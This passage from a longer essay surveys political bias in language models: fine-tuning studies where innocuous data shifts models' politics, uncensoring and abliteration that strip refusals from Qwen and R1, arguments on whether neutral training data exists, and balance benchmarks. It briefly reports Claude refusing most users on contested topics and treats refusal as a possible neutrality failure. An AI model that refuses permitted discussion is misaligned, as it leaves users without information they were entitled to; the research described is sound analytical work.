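Fine-tuning can change a model's answers more strongly, but the change may spread far beyond the subject of the examples. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) had Claude Opus 4 write right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to each of 200 economics questions. The answers were factually defensible, used dry academic prose and never mentioned parties or politicians. All passed OpenAI's moderation checks.

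The researchers then fine-tuned copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the different sets. They asked each copy about subjects the examples never covered, including criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste. Another model rated the political lean of the answers from 0 to 1. The researchers did the same with smaller sets of practical advice.

| Training examples | Number | Average shift on other subjects |
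|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning economics | 200 | 0.186 to the right |
| Left-leaning economics | 200 | 0.168 to the left |
| Right-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | 0.135 to the right |
| Left-leaning business and finance advice | 62 | 0.131 to the left |
| Workplace advice with a focus on diversity | 50 | 0.152 to the left |

Some answers were extreme. Asked about the writer Charles Murray, a copy trained on right-leaning economics said that genes explain most of the gap in IQ scores between Black and white people, a claim the original model dismissed. A copy trained on left-leaning economics argued that redistributing power typically requires violence or a credible threat of it. A user who read the economics answers would have had no reason to expect either claim.

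The "balanced" answers also moved the model to the right. They weren't necessarily biased, since GPT-4.1 may have started to the left of what the researchers considered balanced. Still, a user's even-handed examples on one subject may also change the model's answers on others.

The effect was weaker in an open-weight model. When Graham and colleagues repeated the economics experiment on the 12-billion-weight Gemma 3, the average shift was 0.04 to the right or 0.09 to the left. Mixing in an equal number of ordinary assistant examples also reduced the shift in GPT-4.1. A significant shift remained in only two of ten subject areas with right-leaning economics, but in all ten, at about half the original size, with left-leaning economics. On an existing set of opinion-survey questions, both copies moved only slightly in the expected directions, so the large shifts in the table may depend partly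 on the questions the researchers chose.

Fine-tuning a model on examples with no political or economic content can still change its political answers. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained two copies of Qwen2.5-32B to name a favourite sports team. One copy saw 98 examples with teams from coastal American states, and the other saw 99 with teams from the South. Terry expected the coastal copy to become more liberal and the Southern copy more conservative.

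Neither trained copy clearly did so. Both became more supportive of gun rights, usually a conservative position, and of abortion, usually a liberal one. The original model almost always rated its support for gay marriage at 9 out of 9, but both copies occasionally gave it a 1. When Terry asked the copies to explain their unusual scores, they sometimes contradicted themselves or wrote nonsense.

Terry suggests that training on 100 confident one-line answers may have taught the model to express opinions of any kind, or made it less coherent. Neither explanation requires sports teams to carry a hidden political message. Either way, a home user's training set can look harmless and still make the model's political answers erratic.

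The same problem appeared in Kamal and colleagues' experiments, where non-political training text moved Political Compass scores about as often as political text did. They used one political and one non-political dataset for each of four tasks, such as summarising and answering questions. Mistral's social and economic scores changed significantly after every kind of training. Llama 3's social score changed after all four non-political datasets but only three of the four political ones. They also found no clear difference between political and non-political text on another political quiz, 8 Values.

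They argue that this casts doubt on the tests, since people don't change their politics after reading mathematical formulas. A score that moves towards the centre after fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence that the correction worked.

Training a model to be balanced is also difficult because somebody has to write examples of balance. The method in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) rewards answers that fall between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example on the same topic. The paper acknowledges that if the left-leaning examples are systematically more extreme than the right-leaning ones, the model learns to treat an off-centre position as balanced.

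Covering politics broadly also takes many more examples than most hobbyists would write by hand. For an experiment on even-handedness, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) generated 3,240 new pairs of prompts across 60 broad categories and nine kinds of task, and used them to train small add-ons for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1, a model that runs on many home computers. A hobbyist could therefore do the training, but checking thousands of examples for slant is a much bigger job.

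### Starting again from nothing

Pretraining a new model would give the user control over all of its training text, but hardly anyone can afford it. The $35,000 in the table paid for one of Tice and colleagues' experimental models. The smaller Olmo 3 model is about the same size but was trained on about 11 times as much text before post-training. At the same rate, that would cost nearly $400,000, not counting staff or failed attempts.

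A model trained by a lone user might not be very different politically, because the user would almost certainly rely on the same public web collections and chatbot-written examples as other developers.

### When the user becomes the curator

A user who trains a model does the same job as the company they distrust, but with fewer ways to check the results, usually just one computer and their own judgement. Even Perplexity, which had engineers and human experts, didn't notice at first that compressing R1 1776 had brought back the model's refusals.

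The biggest difficulty is knowing which subjects to test. Someone who fine-tunes a model on economics will naturally test it on economics, where the answers should look right. Graham and colleagues found changes in other areas because they had prepared questions on many unrelated subjects, and they note that their method can't detect a shift in an area they didn't think of. Ordinary quality tests don't reveal these changes either. The team's politically trained copies of GPT-4.1 scored within one percentage point of the original on school-level maths problems.

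The user's own politics make checking even harder. A person who writes 200 economics answers presumably believes them, so when the model's answers on crime or the environment shift toward similar views, the user may see the change as an improvement. A friend who disagrees with the user would probably be a better tester.

A quick test before training can catch some problems. Graham and colleagues put five of the training examples into the original model's prompt and asked it about other subjects. The answers often showed which way fine-tuning would later push the model, but they understated the size of the shift and sometimes did not show it at all. After training, the user can ask the original and new versions the same questions, including some on subjects unrelated to the examples.

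These difficulties are a good reason to start with a system prompt, which the user can read and delete if it goes wrong. A fault introduced by fine-tuning is somewhere in the model's billions of numbers, and the only sure remedy is to go back to the original file.

### What local users can do that others can't

Users of hosted models face many of the same problems with less control. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), scripted users told commercial assistants their politics and then asked identical questions. Grok accommodated conservatives but gave liberals centrist answers. Claude refused to answer most users on contested topics, and engaged more with conservatives without adopting their views. The paper warns that whoever controls an assistant's alignment controls a form of political speech "that can be changed without notice".

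A provider can't change a model the user has already downloaded, so a local user who finds a version that passes their tests can keep using it. They also control what the prompt says about them, so they can leave out their politics or claim the opposite views. If a model is slanted on a subject they care about, they can switch to another the same day and keep the old one.

These advantages make correction more practical at home than on a company's website, at least for people willing to do the testing. But nearly all of them come from having the weights, so an ordinary open-weight model offers them too. An uncensored version helps mainly when the original refuses to discuss the subject at all, as Qwen usually did with Tiananmen. Even then, a system prompt alone might have been enough, but Ko tried his only on the abliterated version.

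## Could any choice of training data be neutral?

People who say that uncensoring "merely shifts" bias usually rely on an argument like this:

1. Somebody chose the text that each model learned from.
2. No choice of text is neutral.
3. Uncensoring a model changes whose choices shape its answers.
4. So uncensoring only moves bias from one curator to another.

Somebody chose the text a model is trained on. Even a curator who kept all of Common Crawl would be relying on the crawler's selection of sites. *The Return of Pseudosciences in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that every existing data source is biased in some way, and that careful curation alone can't make a model "value-free".

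The claim that uncensoring a model changes whose choices shape its answers is only partly true. It applies much better to fine-tuning on new answers than to abliteration, which adds no training text.

The bigger problem is that the conclusion follows only if all collections of text are equally biased, or if nobody can compare them. One collection may be much less slanted than another even if neither is neutral, just as a clock that loses a second a day is better than one that loses an hour.

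### Why a learner needs assumptions

Some people cite a result from computer science to defend the claim that no choice of training data is neutral. In *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980), Tom Mitchell showed that a program can't generalise from examples without some prior assumption. He used "bias" to mean any reason for preferring one generalisation over another, apart from how well it fits the examples.

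Suppose a program has to learn which web pages to keep. It knows three things about each page: whether it is long, whether it has links, and whether it contains swearing. That gives eight kinds of page. A rule must say "keep" or "discard" for each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. A curator has labelled five kinds:

| Long? | Links? | Swearing? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Keep |
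| Yes | No | No | Keep |
| No | Yes | No | Keep |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Discard |
| No | No | Yes | Discard |

Three kinds have no label, and each could go either way, so 2³ = 8 rules fit everything the program has seen.

| Rule | Short, no links, no swearing | Long, no links, swearing | Short, links, swearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| 2 | Keep | Keep | Discard |
| 3 | Keep | Discard | Keep |
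| 4 | Keep | Discard | Discard |
| 5 | Discard | Keep | Keep |
| 6 | Discard | Keep | Discard |
| 7 | Discard | Discard | Keep |
| 8 | Discard | Discard | Discard |

In every column, four rules keep the page and four discard it, so the labels alone provide no basis for choosing either answer for a page the program hasn't seen. Labelling more kinds of page doesn't solve the problem. With seven kinds labelled, two rules would remain, and one would keep the eighth kind while the other would discard it.

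Most people would pick rule 4, which discards pages with swearing, because it is the only one of the eight that depends on a single feature. But that preference for simple rules comes from the person, not from the labels.

Mitchell's argument proves that a learner needs some assumption, but not that it needs a political one. A preference for simple rules, for example, doesn't favour any party. The politics of Feng and colleagues' models generally moved with the training text and weren't fixed by built-in assumptions. Anyone who cites Mitchell to show that every language model must be politically slanted is using "bias" in two senses.

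A language model in effect works on the assumption that new text will resemble its training text. That assumption is apolitical, but it can still pass on a political slant. If most of the training text describes Taiwan in Beijing's terms, the model will tend to do the same. The argument therefore depends on whether the training text itself could be neutral.

### What would a neutral collection contain?

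In Ceron and colleagues' sample of RefinedWeb, documents supporting a "liberal society" outnumbered those opposing it by about three to one. A curator who wanted this part of the collection to be neutral could choose among several standards.

One possible neutral choice is to leave the proportions in the collected text as they are. *Managing Bias in Human-Annotated Data* (2021) warns that removing bias can give users a picture that differs from the real world. For example, if nine in ten nurses in a country are women, evening out the pronouns in text about nurses makes the text less accurate, although some people would consider it fairer. However, the web is not an accurate sample of the world either, because it overrepresents people who publish a lot online.

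Another standard is to give both sides equal weight, which would mean dropping about two thirds of the supporting documents or using each opposing one about three times. The curator could also match public opinion, but would have to pick a country and a year. Weighting documents by the evidence for their claims works for factual questions, but evidence alone can't settle how liberal a society should be.

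These standards produce different collections from the same pages, and choosing a standard requires judging what neutrality is for. Even a collection that met one of them might not produce a neutral model, since post-training can exaggerate small imbalances. Most people who try to define neutrality therefore apply it to a model's answers instead of its training text.

### Impossible, but a matter of degree

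In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) agree that no model can be perfectly neutral. The ideal of neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, which not everyone shares. Moderate views are also a political position, so a model can't become neutral by aiming for the middle. Staying silent tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Because a model picks its words partly at random, it could be neutral on average and still give one-sided answers in particular conversations.

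"Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible" argues that some models can still be more neutral than others, borrowing the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality "can be a matter of degree." It describes eight ways to get closer to neutrality. A model can refuse political questions, avoid answering them directly, present all reasonable views, or label its own answers as slanted. A developer can make a model treat all users alike, adapt it to each user's politics, or publish its known biases. Many models with different slants can also exist side by side.

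Some of these techniques conflict, so they may not all approximate the same thing. For example, a model can't both treat all users alike and adapt to each user's politics. Sources also differ on refusal. Fisher and colleagues count it as a way to approximate neutrality, although they note that refusing only one side's requests makes a model biased. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), which sets standards for grading models' answers, treats refusing to write from a requested perspective as a failure of neutrality. An uncensored model could therefore be less neutral than its parent by the first standard and more neutral by the second.

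Still, people can compare two models without agreeing on what a perfect one would look like. Fisher and colleagues asked several models for their views on political statements. GPT-4o presented a range of views in 99.3% of its answers, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without acknowledging it in about 21%. GPT-4o also labelled the answers, and human annotators checked only a small sample, so the exact figures are uncertain. But a user who wants several views has good reason to prefer GPT-4o to R1. However, no single scale would rank every pair of models. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* reaches a similar conclusion and uses different standards for different kinds of request.

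### When the bias is an error

Some slanted answers are false. Abliteration made Qwen more likely to state that the army fired on civilians in Beijing in 1989. Because that is true, the change removed some bias rather than only replacing the Chinese government's opinion with someone else's. According to *Data, Power and Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), changing the data has reduced bias in narrowly defined contexts, although the paper questions whether data can be objective.

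Censors also say they are correcting errors, and someone has to decide what counts as established. But other people can check a factual claim against documents, whatever the politics of the person who made it. That is how Naseh and colleagues could dispute R1 1776's account of the dissident Qin Yongmin.

This defence applies only to questions the evidence can settle. In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, Ko writes that the official death toll for 1989 is usually given as 241, including soldiers, while other estimates range from several hundred to several thousand. A model that states any exact number as certain is therefore overconfident.

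Some claims that look factual also depend on a definition. For example, "Taiwan is part of China" is false if "China" means the People's Republic and the question is who governs Taiwan. But Ko points out that the constitution of the Republic of China, the state that governs Taiwan, doesn't use "China" as a name for the People's Republic. In 1992, the Republic's National Unification Council said that "one China" meant the Republic of China. Someone in Taipei could therefore agree with the sentence and still reject Beijing's claim to Taiwan. A curator who marked it as false would be taking a side in Taiwan's own debate. "The People's Republic governs Taiwan" is a better test of factual accuracy because it avoids this ambiguity.

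### Balance between the sides

AI companies mostly aim for balance. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests six models with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as a request to defend Democratic healthcare policy paired with one to defend Republican policy. A grading model checks whether both answers show similar depth, engagement and evidence. Scores ranged from 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 66% for Llama 4, the only open-weight model tested. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5.

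OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics. A grading model checks the answers for five kinds of bias, including political opinions that the tested model presents as its own and language that amplifies the user's anger. A model that matched liberals' and conservatives' anger equally could do well on Anthropic's main measure and badly on OpenAI's. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not get a perfect score.

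Neither test measures what the public thinks of the answers. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* does, and defines a neutral answer as one with "maximum equal approval". To find it, the researchers first discard any answer if another gets more approval from one side and no less from the other. They then choose the remaining answer with the smallest gap in approval between the sides. The table shows average approval, from 0 to 1, for four kinds of answer from GPT-5.4 on 20 American issues.

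| Kind of answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Written from the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Written from the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| The model's default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| One paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The two-paragraph answer met the definition on 60% of the issues, more often than any other kind. On average, people's approval of it was less than 10% lower than their approval of an answer that took their side. On abortion, however, conservatives' approval was 26% lower, because some disliked seeing the other side's argument at all.

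Presenting opposing views as equally credible can also mislead when the evidence clearly favours one. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) calls this "false balance". It describes how people can pressure journalists into including false claims by accusing them of bias. The same tactic could work on an AI company that wants to look neutral.

Defenders of balance usually reply that it should apply only where reasonable people can disagree. The approval study, for example, asked about support for carbon taxes, not whether the climate is changing. OpenAI expects a model to cover several views only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist". *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), an audit of two online encyclopedias, adapts Wikipedia's rule that articles should present significant views in proportion and not exaggerate fringe ones. These limits deal with the worst cases, but someone still has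 to decide which views are legitimate and which fringe.

Graders can disagree even when they follow the same instructions. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked. GPT-5 and the other grader disagreed most about Llama 4.

Balance can also involve more than two sides. *Polistemics* (2026) tested how fairly models presented the positions of several parties in Germany and the Netherlands. With good information, the scores for German parties were all between 94% and 99%. But when relevant information was missing, Qwen's score for one left-wing party, Die Linke, was 28 points below its scores for the others. A test that only compared left with right could miss this gap. In the American approval study, too, people's views on labour unions and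 the death penalty had little to do with their position on the usual liberal–conservative scale.

### Many models with declared slants

Hartford wanted different groups to have their own models, which would make perfect neutrality in any one of them less important. Fisher and colleagues compare this idea to a free press, where individual newspapers are slanted but readers can choose among them. They suggest giving each model a "political nutrition label" that lists its leanings and their likely sources.

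The newspaper comparison works only if people read more than one newspaper. Many people prefer models that agree with them. Labeling a model's bias may not protect them, since Fisher and colleagues cite research in which biased models influenced people who knew about the bias. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* argues that one source everybody trusts is better than conflicting sources trusted by rival groups.

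On the other hand, a single trusted source would spread its mistakes to everyone, and whoever controlled it would have a lot of power. The two approaches are compatible, because the approach in the approval study requires only that some widely used models be broadly trusted, not that every model be neutral. Demand for balanced models may also be high enough for them to survive alongside partisan ones. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors found that a small change to the prompt can make many models' answers more neutral, and that more users trust the result.

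### When a shift is an improvement

If uncensoring only moved bias from one curator to another, the user could still be better off, depending on how strong the bias is, what it favors, who controls it, and who can see it. A change can be better for the user in one of these respects and worse in another.

To judge how strong a bias is, we need a neutral point to measure from. If zero on Ko's paired score is neutral, then in Simplified Chinese abliteration weakened Qwen's bias about Taiwan's status, but in Traditional Chinese it replaced a slight lean towards Beijing's side with a stronger lean towards Taiwan's. Someone who thinks Taiwan's side is factually right would call both changes improvements, while a supporter of Beijing would say both made the model worse.

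Control and visibility can change separately, as three cases from earlier sections illustrate.

| Change | Effect on the slant | Who controls it now | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abliterating Qwen | Moves towards Taiwan's side | Mostly still Alibaba | Harder to notice, because slanted answers replace obvious refusals |
| Retraining R1 as R1 1776 | Moves away from Beijing's positions, perhaps too far | Perplexity, on the subjects it retrained | Outsiders can question the model but can't read the new training answers |
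| Giving the abliterated Qwen Ko's system prompt | Moves almost completely to Taiwan's side | The user | The user can read all four sentences |

The system prompt produces the strongest slant of the three, but it is the easiest to inspect and remove. A user might reasonably prefer that to a weaker slant hidden in the weights. But if a teacher writes the prompt and pupils read only the answers, the pupils get the strong slant without being able to see or change the prompt.

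Demartini, Roitero and Mizzaro (2023) argue in *Data Bias Management* that developers shouldn't always remove bias from data, and that researchers should put more effort into identifying it, measuring it and showing it to users. *Social Inclusion in Curated Contexts* (2022) explains that museums and archives set an explicit policy and choose items according to it, rather than trying to collect an unbiased sample of everything. A curator of training text could likewise publish a policy, along with the text itself. This wouldn't make the collection neutral, but critics could argue with the policy and check whether the curator had followed it.

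### How different are the models?

A wide choice of models helps only if their answers differ. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 people and groups producing uncensored models, but most of them started from Llama, Gemma, Mistral or Qwen. The choice of starting point also seems to be narrowing. *The ATOM Report* (2026) found that Qwen's share of all new adaptations of open models, not just uncensored ones, rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026.

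A thousand abliterated copies of Qwen wouldn't offer a thousand political viewpoints, because they would all start from Alibaba's training. The copies could differ somewhat, since the edits vary in method and strength, but Ko's comparison of Bolt and Qwen suggests they would probably differ less than models from different families do.

Fine-tuning on new text can create larger differences, so a Republican model and a Muslim model could disagree substantially on the subjects their new text covered. If both started from Qwen, they might still give much the same answers on other subjects.
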